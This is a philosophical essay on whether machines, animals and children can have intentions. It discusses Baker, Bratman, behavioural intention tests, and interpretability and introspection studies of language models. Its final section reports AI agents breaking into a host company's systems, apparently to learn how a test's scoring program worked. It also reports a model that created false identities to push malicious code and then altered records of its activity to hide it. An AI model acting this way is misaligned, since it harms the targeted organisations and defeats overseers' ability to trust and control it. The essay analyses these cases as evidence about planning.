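An opponent of M can accept nearly all of this evidence but reserve the word "intention" for beings with the concept, calling the baby's state a proto-intention, the rat's a desire joined to something like a belief, and the raven's a liking for stones. A supporter of M can call all of them simple intentions. Further experiments may not end the dispute. *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) takes a similar view of research on whether chimpanzees understand causes.

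The disagreement is partly substantive, because both sides can say what they think an intention does. On Bratman's account, a creature has an intention if it settles on a future action, looks for means, and rules out what would get in the way. An opponent who accepts this account can't deny that a creature has intentions merely because it lacks the concept, but can still point out that there is no clear evidence that babies, rats and ravens meet these conditions.

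Children of two or three come closest, since they talk about themselves, announce what they are going to do, and sometimes keep to it when something more attractive turns up. If one of them did all this but failed even the simplest tests for understanding intentions, M's defender would have a real example. The research on failed attempts makes this unlikely, since it suggests that many children pass such tests before they can say much about their plans. But even if every child acquired the concept of intention before making her first plan, it would not follow that she needed it to plan. Children who have never walked can still learn to talk, for example, even though most children walk before they talk in sentences.

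## The argument that machines cannot intend

In 1981, Baker argued that computers cannot act because intending requires being able to think of oneself as "I". M can do this, so the argument does not apply to M. But Baker reasons as M's opponents do, by identifying a thought that something cannot have and concluding that it has no intentions. Children start to say "I" and to talk about intentions within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell from them whether intending depends on either ability.

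### Three premises and a millionaire

Baker states her argument briefly:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, a being must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker treats the first premise as a definition, since she takes an agent to be a being that can formulate intentions. The second premise relies on Castañeda's theory that to intend is to endorse a practition such as "I to go home". If Jones intends to go home, he has to think of the person going home as himself, not just as a man who happens to be Jones. Some intentions appear to be about other people, as when Jake intends Dan to go home. Baker suggests that, so far as this is an intention, Jake intends to do something himself that will get Dan to leave, such as telling him to go.

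To explain "irreducible", Baker tells a story about J. Johnson, a millionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave in Vermont. He forgets who he is and ends up poor, working on a sheep farm. From newspaper stories about the missing J. Johnson, he comes to believe that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that mismanagement has ruined J. Johnson. Now he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson is not. Believing that J. Johnson is rich is therefore different from believing that he himself is rich, since he can have either belief without the other. She thinks the same would happen with any name or description we put in place of "I".

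She adds that a being that can think "I" can also think of its thoughts as its own. She means this in a weak sense, in which it is enough to have states that one could express by saying something like "I am wounded". M can think that, so her claim does not exclude M, even though M has no thoughts about its intentions. M also already has thoughts of the kind that Baker requires for intending.

### Why a program could not supply an "I"

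Baker grants, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts, if this means only that they have internal states with content such as "2 + 2 = 4". She also agrees that a computer can refer to itself by printing a sentence containing "I". A label that reads "Don't drink me" on a bottle of poison can also refer to itself.

Baker thinks nobody can list observable conditions that would prove that something has a first-person perspective, so she asks whether a program could produce one. A program, as she understands it, uses rules to turn separate items of information into something else. Following Hubert Dreyfus, she doubts that we could divide what people know about their world into separate items. Her more important objection is that no rule leads from facts about a person to that person's thought "I am the one". Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he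 had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. More information might have helped him, but Baker says no amount of it compels the conclusion. He could not have reached it without some earlier beliefs about himself.

Baker argues that better hardware could do what programs cannot only if the machine were capable of getting into Johnson's position, and she thinks no machine is. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack instead, but she can't be wrong about who is having it. Baker contrasts her with a computer, Q, which answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q tells the two apart when an answer calls for their names, but when it calls for "I", Q always answers as if it were R. Smith could not make this mistake, so Baker concludes that computers use "I" as just another name. She compares a computer that scans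 itself to a refrigerator that defrosts itself. For the refrigerator, defrosting itself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

The example of Q proves less than this. A child who had swapped "I" and "you" would also give wrong answers, but we would say she had confused the words, especially if she still reached for food when hungry. To tell whether Q is only confusing words, we would have to see what its states make it do, for instance whether, when Q overheats, it turns on its own fan or R's.

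We can also put a machine in something like Johnson's position. Suppose two delivery robots share a map that labels each with a number, and robot 2 loses the record of its own number. It receives the message "Robot 2 is about to roll off the kerb", stores it, and rolls on. It stops when its own sensor detects the edge. Baker could reply that the sensor's signal amounts only to "edge ahead", which doesn't refer to the robot, so the robot still has no "I". The reply is fair, but it makes the robot look rather like a dog, and Baker thinks dogs do things intentionally.

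### What Baker allows to dogs and children

In the same paper, Baker also denies that dogs and chimpanzees are agents in anything like the way we are. She says they can't entertain propositions and so can't form the thoughts that full agency requires.

This admission weakens her argument that machines cannot engage in intentional behaviour of any kind, and so cannot lie, try to avoid mistakes, or be malevolent. If a dog can dig intentionally without being able to formulate an intention, her premises show at most that machines are not full agents. She would need another argument to show that machines can't act intentionally in the way dogs do.

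The example of the dogs does little for M's case, since digging intentionally takes much less than planning at nine to do something at noon. Baker's footnote about young children helps more. She takes it for granted that they have intentions, even if they lack the concept of causality, and chose her condition on Woodrow Wilson's beliefs to fit. By the same method, if children who lack the concept of intention seem to have intentions, we could refuse to make that concept a condition of intending. But the method could also undermine Baker's own argument. She doesn't say how young the children are, and if some of them do not yet think of themselves as "I", her second premise is false.

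### Berkich's reply

Berkich strengthens Baker's argument before attacking it. Her third premise is only that machines lack a first-person perspective, which might change, but she wants to show that they could never act. He therefore revises the premise to state that machines *necessarily* lack one. He also limits the conclusion to "original" agency, because one might still credit a machine with agency derived from its designer's.

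He then denies that intending requires an "I"-thought. He relies on Davidson's account of acting with an intention, which does not mention "I" and requires only that a desire and a belief cause the action in the right way.

Baker could answer that a man who boards a plane in order to reach London must believe that *he himself* will get there. Berkich replies that the man need only believe this of the person who is in fact himself. Philosophers call this a *de re* belief, a belief about a particular thing however the believer thinks of it. But a *de re* belief is too weak to explain why the man boards. Suppose Johnson reads that J. Johnson can recover a fortune by signing a form. He believes this of a man who is in fact himself, but he doesn't sign because he doesn't realize that he is J. Johnson.

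Berkich's argument is stronger when he leaves who is acting out of the belief. He says he simply believes that doing one thing will achieve another, and does it. M might also think "pulling the rope brings up the bucket", and pull, without thinking about who is pulling. It is harder to plan without thinking about who will act. If M thinks at nine o'clock that fetching water at noon would fill the jar, that thought doesn't settle whether M or the neighbour is to fetch it. Davidson's account is also about what people intend *in acting*, and he later accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do.

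Berkich also thinks Castañeda's theory makes intending too slow. If Thog the caveman had to endorse "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed it, he would lose several seconds, and the sabre-toothed tiger would probably catch him. This objection is weak, because Baker says a person need not put an intention into words, so endorsing the thought might take Thog no longer than noticing the tree.

Berkich replies to the third premise that Baker's idea of a program is too narrow. He compares such a program to a toy car that came with notched discs. The notches moved a lever that turned the wheels, so whoever cut them had already chosen the route. Many machines, by contrast, can sense obstacles, learn by trial and error, evolve through mutation and selection, or write further programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control, but mapped the ground and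 worked out the routes themselves. Berkich calls this forming intentions "of the crudest sort", and admits that further argument is needed to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

These examples show that a machine's information need not come from its programmer. That does not answer Baker's point about inference, because a rover could collect a million facts about a certain rover without any of them implying "I am that rover". But the rover's cameras supply a different kind of information. They show a rock ahead, and "ahead" already depends on where the rover is. A machine with sensors therefore does not have to derive a point of view from descriptions of itself, though this leaves open whether it is aware of anything from that point of view.

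*Baker's Argument*, from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, says Baker should have asked whether a first-person perspective could result from a series of small, precise steps, not whether a programmer could write one. It concedes that nobody knows, and that there is a presumption in her favour because the question is part of the apparently intractable problem of machine consciousness. This concedes too much. Baker's 1981 argument was about thinking "I" and deliberately set aside the objection that machines cannot think at all, so it would be a different argument if it needed a premise about consciousness.

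### The second premise after 1981

Baker's own later work is a stronger objection to the second premise than Berkich's. She came to grade agents as minimal, rational and moral, and her minimal agents have only the rudimentary first-person perspective, so she no longer held that every agent needs a concept of itself. She could keep the second premise by restricting it to the intentions of rational agents. But then the first premise must be about rational agents too, and it follows only that machines are not rational agents.

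M is less likely to count as intending if intending requires the robust perspective as Baker later defined it. In her article *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, which shares its title with her book, she distinguishes "I am registered to vote" from "I believe that I am registered to vote". By then she held that the robust perspective requires thoughts of the second kind, in which someone ascribes a first-person thought to herself. M can think "I am going to the well", but if it has no concept of belief, it can't think "I believe that I am going to the well". The example of Jones, however, gives no reason to require this for intending. Jones has to think "I to go home", but he doesn't have to ascribe that thought to himself.

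Baker can still deny that machines have even the rudimentary first-person perspective, because she thinks it requires consciousness. On her view, a robot that stopped at the kerb would be a minimal agent only if it were conscious. She may be right, but the story of J. Johnson does not support the consciousness requirement, since he is conscious throughout and lacks only a thought.

Baker (2008) leaves the matter more open in *What does it mean to be one of us?*, which discusses Jan Bransen's view that responsible agents are those who can give and ask for reasons. Answering on Bransen's behalf, she says that domestic robots might someday meet his conditions, and that we should then include them. She adds that his conditions require a robust first-person perspective. But if machines necessarily lacked that perspective, no robot could meet his conditions.

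### A child's first "I"-thought

Baker continued to hold that no one can deduce an "I"-thought from third-person facts. She argues that "I wonder how I'm going to die" does not follow from "LB wonders how LB is going to die", where LB is Baker herself. If she is right, and every inference to an "I"-thought needs another "I"-thought among its premises, then neither a child nor a computer can infer its first one. However many facts about Anna a small girl's parents tell her, it will not follow that she is Anna. Since children do come to think "I", they must get their first "I"-thought in some other way.

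Baker's explanation is that a child who has learned concepts such as water, ball and want is ready to learn "mine". Berkich complains that she doesn't explain how a child gets from the rudimentary stage to the later ones. Michael Pauen's work suggests part of an answer. Phenomenology and Mind's *Naturalism, the First-Person Perspective and the Embodied Mind* (2014) summarises his view that nobody can identify herself in reflection unless she is already aware of herself in some simpler way. On his view, this simpler awareness begins with recognising her body as her own. As evidence that this starts early, Reichlin cites the finding that babies, within hours of birth, react more strongly when an experimenter touches their cheek than when they touch it themselves. If Pauen is right, a child who learns "I" is learning to express an awareness she already had.

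Baker could say that a child has something else that a computer lacks, a capacity to *develop* the capacity to think "I". She compares this to an infant's capacity to learn to ride a bicycle. But we credit infants with such a capacity because we have seen children learn, and doing so doesn't explain how they learn. No computer had learned to think "I" by 1981, but that does not show that none could.

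Baker could also say that computers, unlike children, only follow rules, but this confuses rules of inference with the rules that govern circuits. Oedipus lacked a rule of inference that would have taken him from some of his beliefs to another. The rules that govern a computer's circuits are not inferences that the computer makes, just as the laws of chemistry that govern M's brain are not premises in its reasoning about the roof. Baker has "no doubt" that something in her brain makes her "I"-thoughts possible, and that the capacity for them is a product of natural selection. If brains can produce such thoughts without inferring them from third-person facts, the gap between "J. Johnson is rich" and "I am rich" is no reason to think that circuits cannot.

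This does not show that circuits can produce "I"-thoughts either. Brains may produce them through something no circuit has, and Baker's later work suggests that this could be consciousness. But in that case, the impossibility of inferring a first "I"-thought does not support her conclusion. She did not show that her third premise is true of every machine, though it may well have been true of the computers she knew, such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which used "I" simply as another name for itself.

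## Judging whether an AI system acts on intentions

SHRDLU could print "I" but could produce little text about intentions. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can write an explanation of how an intention differs from a wish, a discussion of the toxin puzzle, and a statement that it intends to check its work. The question is whether a model that writes fluently about intentions has any, whereas for M, which never mentions them, the question was whether it could have them anyway.

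We can't tell whether a model has intentions from whether it talks about them. A model learns to write "I intend to" from people who had intentions, and it would write this whether or not it had any itself. A company could also train a model to deny having intentions, so a denial wouldn't show that it had none.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why talk once seemed to be better evidence of thought. Descartes believed that the sensible use of words was the only reliable outward sign of thought, because no machine could answer appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Language models now do much of this. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that although this impression can go beyond the evidence,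 it doesn't follow that every attribution of a mental state to a machine is mistaken.

### What a minimal intention would require

Suppose a program has the job of getting a customer to Vienna by Friday evening. If Bratman is right about what intentions do, a minimal intention to get her there would be a state that represents this outcome, persists while the program deals with other things, rules out a meeting for her in Paris on Friday afternoon, and makes the program look for a flight if the train is full. A thermostat fails the last two requirements, because it has nothing to rule out and only one means. A chess program that works out every move afresh chooses means to winning, but it carries no plan from one move to the next. If it attacks on the same side for five moves, it does so only because the attack came out best each time.

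A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A plan could still persist across steps, either in internal activity that later steps draw on or in the text itself, as when a model writes "book the flight first" in its notes. The note alone is not an intention. To judge whether the system intends to book the flight first, we would have to see whether it acts on the note, keeps to it when something else comes up, and drops it when the flight no longer makes sense.

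On Castañeda's theory, the program would also need a thought of the form "I to get her to Vienna". Baker argued in 1981 that no machine could have such a thought. Her argument doesn't show this, so it is worth asking how far machines meet the other requirements.

### Would it still act if the outcome were secure?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that does not rely on what a system says about itself. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, supposing that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going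 to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if only the car's destruction were certain. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

To make this exact, Ward and colleagues use a causal model with three kinds of variable: things that happen by chance or as effects, the agent's decision, and the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things go for it. A policy is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

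expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcome held as π would have made it.

The outcome may be a set of several outcomes, as long as no smaller subset would satisfy the inequality.

One of their examples, slightly changed, shows how the numbers work. A program chooses what to show a user each evening. The user is in the mood for comedy on half of all evenings and for drama on the other half, and the program can't tell which. He watches anything that suits his mood, and he always watches a certain addictive series, which also keeps him up late. The program scores 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. Its expected scores are:

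| Programme shown | Normally | If he will watch anyway | If he will be up late anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive series | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drama | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The program shows the series. If he were guaranteed to watch either way, comedy would score as well as the series (1 ≤ 1), so the program intends to make him watch. If he were guaranteed to stay up late either way, comedy would still score only 0.5, so the late night is a side effect. But suppose the program gets its point only if he is still awake at midnight to see an advertisement, and only the series keeps him up. Then comedy would score as well as the series if he were guaranteed to stay up either way, so the program intends to keep him up as a means to showing him the advertisement.

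The definition also excludes lucky outcomes. If the user sometimes falls asleep with the television on, and this counts as watching, the program doesn't intend the watching on those evenings, because it would have happened whatever the program showed.

The reference to sets covers agents who have several reasons for an action. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 3 and gets three benefits worth 2 each: she helps people, impresses her friends, and saves tax. Giving leaves her 3 better off. If she would get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would leave her 2 better off, so she would still give. If she would get two anyway, keeping it would leave her 4 better off, so she would stop. Any two of the benefits therefore form a set just large enough to change her decision, and she intends each benefit because each belongs to such a set. She does not intend to receive the charity's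 newsletter, because no such set needs to include it.

M passes this test, since it would not go to the well if the jar were already full. A cat that stops stalking a bird once somebody has fed it also passes. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future. They also suggest that their definition captures commitment because it applies to whole policies, which include future decisions. This seems to overstate what the definition captures, since the chess program can follow a policy without ever having settled on the move after next. Passing the test is good evidence that an outcome guides the choice of means, but it does not show that a plan persists.

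### Testing a game player and a chatbot

We usually can't observe a machine's utilities or its beliefs about causes directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then does something else. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however we change its circumstances, and changes policy only for a strictly higher utility. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description. Very simple systems also pass the behavioural test. A thermostat, for example, stops heating when the room is already warm.

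Ward and colleagues apply it to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right. A program trained on this version kept running to the right when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin, even though every successful run in training had ended with one. A program trained with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was, and no longer headed for the end of the level once a coin was in front of it. They conclude that this program did intend to get the coin. Someone who had only watched the two programs play the usual version could not have told them apart.

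They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help instead. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get him to seek help. In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned bananas, and kept hinting when he mentioned apples. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered him towards "monkey".

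Another demonstration gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since its behaviour changed once he already knew how. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as the nephew in Chisholm's story did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or naming the explosive may have led GPT-4 to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful.

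The same difficulty affects the heart attack case. The experimenter secures an outcome by adding a sentence, which changes the subject of the conversation as well as the supposed facts. Mentioning an ambulance might make advice about aspirin more likely for reasons unrelated to getting the user to seek help. One could check by adding that an ambulance had been on its way but had broken down. If GPT-4 went back to urging the user to call for help, it would be responding to whether help was coming and not just to the word "ambulance".

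### A word chosen before the line

Even a careful test of this kind does not show whether anything inside the system represents the outcome in advance. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* looked for such a representation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model supplied a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

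The words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the state represents an outcome and guides the means to it. It is less clear that the model had settled on the outcome, since a pattern for "habit" was also active, and a person with two endings in mind may still be deciding between them. The state also had to last only a few words. In this respect the model resembles the baby pulling a cloth to get a toy more than it resembles M at nine in the morning.

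Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a model's uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Models trained only to predict text remain uncertain about the topic of their reply to an open-ended request, while models trained further as chat assistants have largely settled the topic before the first word. If the researchers then supply an opening on a different topic, the chat model becomes less certain about what comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as violating a "cached intention".

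"Cached expectation" would fit the result just as well. Someone who is sure it will rain is surprised when the sun comes out, though she never intended it to rain. The researchers trace part of the effect to an internal measure of surprise, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's earlier predictions. Because the model produces text by predicting it, what it is going to write and what it expects to read are hard to tell apart. One test would be to let the reply continue after the inserted opening. A model that had only expected to write about volcanoes should adjust to the new topic, while a model that had intended to write about them should return to them, at least where the request allowed it.

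### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell an intended word from an unintended one. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The usual reply was that it was an accident.

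The model might have reached this verdict just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" did not fit. To test this, Lindsey recorded the model's pattern of internal activity for the idea of bread and added it while the model was processing the original sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. The model then tended to accept the word as its own. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, comparing replies when he added no pattern, the pattern for the word he had filled in, or the pattern for an unrelated word. Another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. The matching pattern made such replies less common, provided he added it at certain layers slightly more than halfway through the network. Adding it after the filled-in word, while the model was processing the question about it, had no similar effect. Among the Claude models he compared, Claude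 Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in replies disowning the word.

This shows that the model's answer depended partly on its own earlier internal state, not just on the words in front of it. Lindsey describes such a state as a representation of the model's predicted output, and puts "intentions" in quotation marks. The model also made up reasons why the planted word had come to mind, so its explanations are poor evidence about what happened inside it.

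*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticises a related experiment by Lindsey, who told a model that he might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected thought about 20 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues point out that the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had tampered with it, so the model might have detected only that something was odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four publicly available models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model Lindsey had used, because researchers outside Anthropic cannot access its internal activity.

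Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models notice an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept.

This criticism applies less to the experiment with "bread". An unrelated pattern disturbs the model too, but a matching pattern reduced the denials more, so oddness alone can't explain the result. But Singh and colleagues also argue that a correct report need not come from a representation *of* one's own state. In their example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity gets too large could be quite reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the system. Similarly, a model might have a rule that produces "I meant to" whenever a word matches something active earlier, but such a rule would not give it the concept of intention.

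The wording of the question also matters. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four ways of asking Claude Opus 4.5 whether somebody else had supplied part of its reply. The model answered less accurately when the question did not mention that this can happen, and more detailed questions substantially improved its accuracy. A poor result may therefore be due more to how the question was worded than to the model itself.

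All these experiments test an ability that M lacks, since M doesn't understand the question "Did you mean to?". A model could fail them all and still have minimal intentions. Asvin G. and Lindsey provide some evidence that having intentions and answering questions about them are separate in machines too. Chat models are more certain of what comes next when reading their own text. When five large models answered the same 20 requests, each was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. This implicit recognition appears in how the model continues a text, whether or not anyone asks about it. When someone does ask, the model uses a different internal route, which becomes active only just before it answers.

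### Whether training makes the difference

A different approach looks at how a system came to behave as it does. Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022) argues that only some ways of training a machine give it goals.

In supervised learning, a system receives an input, produces an output, and is then given the correct output. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, its action affects what it faces next, and it receives a numerical reward instead of the right answer. To do well, it often has to choose actions that bring no immediate reward but lead to situations where it can get one.

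One method, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

reward received + γ × (estimate for the best action in the new situation),

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a room has two doors. The left door gives 1 point and leads nowhere. The right door gives nothing but leads to a second room where the system can get 10 points. If γ is 0.9, then once the system has learned what is in the second room, its estimate for the right door rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it starts to choose that door over the left one, which is worth 1. It has come to open the right door because of what opening it leads to. Butlin thinks that this makes it an agent with a goal, while AlexNet merely performs a function, as a heart does.

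We could record everything a reinforcement learner does and use supervised learning to train a second system to do exactly the same. He accepts the surprising consequence that the copy would not be an agent, because no part of its training was sensitive to what its outputs led to. If the copying were perfect, the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues would not distinguish the two systems, since both would change what they did in the same way whenever an experimenter guaranteed an outcome.

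By the standard Butlin set out in 2022, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affect what it reads next. He noted that developers were already sometimes training such models further by reinforcement learning. He thought a chatbot would be capable of acting for the sake of later effects if it could predict how a user would respond, evaluate the possible results, and choose its words accordingly.

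But what he calls a goal requires too little to be an intention. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. A rat that has pressed a lever 500 times out of habit may be an agent on his account, because it learned to press from the rewards that followed. We also can't tell from a system's learning history alone whether its plans persist. A program trained by Q-learning may choose every move afresh, like the chess program, however much it learned from the consequences of earlier moves.

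It is also doubtful that intention requires this particular history. If the copy represented an outcome, held on to it for an hour, and tried other means when the first one failed, we would have the same reasons to say it was settled on the outcome as we have with M, whose past nobody has described. Butlin could reply that without the right history, missing the outcome would not count as a *mistake* by the copy. Hurley faced this problem with animals, and a history of learning is one of the better answers to it. But that answer would give us a reason to care about how a machine learned what its internal states represent, not about whether it learned by reinforcement.

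### Treating a machine as if it wanted something

As Freire and colleagues explain, Daniel Dennett thought we can best predict and explain some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. This approach does not depend on a system's history or internal patterns. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett thought that if the stance works reliably and in detail for a system, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

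Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* approaches the question about chatbots through interpretationism, a related view on which a being's desires are those that figure in the best interpretation of what it does. The hypothesis that GPT-4 wants the user to be safe predicts that it will change its advice when told of an ambulance, and it did. The hypothesis that GPT-4 wants to produce the most likely next word fits whatever it writes, but is useless for prediction unless one already knows which word is most likely.

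On this view, a chatbot may want things. But wanting something is not yet intending it, and an interpreter could tell the difference only from behaviour over time. If a program keeps to what it decided an hour ago when a slightly better option appears, knowing that decision as well as what the program wants helps the interpreter make sense of its behaviour, so the best interpretation includes intentions. Beliefs and desires would be enough to interpret a program that reconsiders every decision at every step.

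Dennett's critics say that people adopt the intentional stance too easily. Freire and colleagues mention Heider and Simmel's film of moving triangles and circles, which viewers saw as chasing and fleeing from each other. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, had a similar effect with superficial verbal tricks. Dennett's followers can answer that in such cases the stance soon stops giving good predictions. This answer is stronger for ELIZA than for language models, which sustain the impression much longer. But a stance that predicts well in conversation might still fail over a week-long task, and it is mainly over longer periods that one can see whether a plan persists.

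### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for responsibility. In outline:

1. Only a being that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires states that mean something to the being itself, and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to where responsibility is concerned.
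4. Language models lack those states and that ability.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

The title refers to the step at which the software picks a token. It often picks at random, in proportion to each token's probability, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet says that this randomness is not a choice among alternatives. Keshet extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

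Keshet is right that drawing a token at random is not choosing. But in the couplet experiment, the line led up to "rabbit" because the token probabilities depended on an ending that the model already represented, not because of the random draw. If there is anything like a choice in a language model, it happens before the draw, and it would still happen if the software always took the most likely token.

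M can say "I am fetching water", but it can't recognise its plan as a commitment or disown it later. If the second premise makes these abilities necessary for responsibility, M is not responsible either, and Keshet's argument is compatible with M having intentions. The argument therefore doesn't show that language models intend nothing, since intending may require less than responsibility does.

One part of Keshet's argument does threaten minimal intention: the claim that a model's states are about something only for the people who interpret them. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature in this sense, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. If the same is true of the pattern for "rabbit", the model does not represent an outcome, so it fails the first requirement for a minimal intention.

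Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's states can represent things independently of our interpretation, and no experiment of the kind described so far will decide it. Fred Dretske, whose theory Butlin modifies, held that an internal state represents something if it is correlated with that thing and, through learning, comes to control behaviour because of the correlation. A bird's visual state represents red pellets if the bird learns to peck when it is in that state because pellets are there, whether or not anyone interprets the state that way. A machine's states could meet the same conditions, and Butlin objected that the theory credits too many machines with agency. Keshet replies that text gives a model only relations between words, not contact with rabbits. That may be true, but the outcome in the couplet was a word, which is something a model does have contact with.

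Fenoglio (2026) makes a broader argument in *Asymmetric Communication*. He holds that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where people challenge each other, give reasons, and bear the consequences. In response to Lindsey's results, he argues that no evidence about a system's behaviour or abilities could show that it occupies such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines one.

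Fenoglio's account is plausible for promising and asserting, which need other people, but a being can intend something on its own. M could go on making plans if its neighbour moved away. The commitments Fenoglio describes belong to full members of a linguistic community, and a machine that had none of them might still have a plan.

### The motive for a break-in

People already attribute motives to machines when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

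We can understand the claim that the agents broke in to learn how the scoring program worked without deciding whether they understood anything about motives. If the claim is right, they probably wouldn't have broken in if they had already had a full description of the program, but might have done so even if they had been given the answers. If they had aimed to steal the answers, we would expect the reverse. Investigators can't rerun the original event, but they can set up similar tasks in isolation, provide either the description or the answers, and see how the agents' behavior changes. The agents' written reasoning is also evidence, but it needs checking in the same way because a model can write down a reason that has little to do with what it does.

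Many agents took part in the attack, so even if it had an overall motive, some of them may not have shared it. Some may only have been doing what others asked. Even strong evidence of a motive doesn't show whether any agent had decided to break in before it started, or whether it chose each step because that step looked best after the last one worked.

Another case shows more signs of planning. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a security test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model researched a piece of software's maintainers, created several false identities, and tried to get one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A false identity is useful only for what one will do with it later, and covering one's tracks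 is useful only if one means to continue or to avoid being found out. The model was therefore choosing means to something that had not yet happened. A sceptic could say that it was reproducing what hackers do in its training texts. To test this, one could have the maintainer approve the code at once. If the model still kept creating false identities, the sceptic's explanation would look more plausible.

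### What would still be undecided

Suppose tests of this kind showed that a machine settles on outcomes, keeps to them for days, and finds new means when the old ones fail. It would then have minimal intentions, at least if its states really represent those outcomes and "I"-thoughts are either unnecessary or something the machine can have. This would not show whether it could endorse its intentions reflectively. Like M with the neighbour's goats, it might carry out a plan that it formed for reasons that no longer hold.

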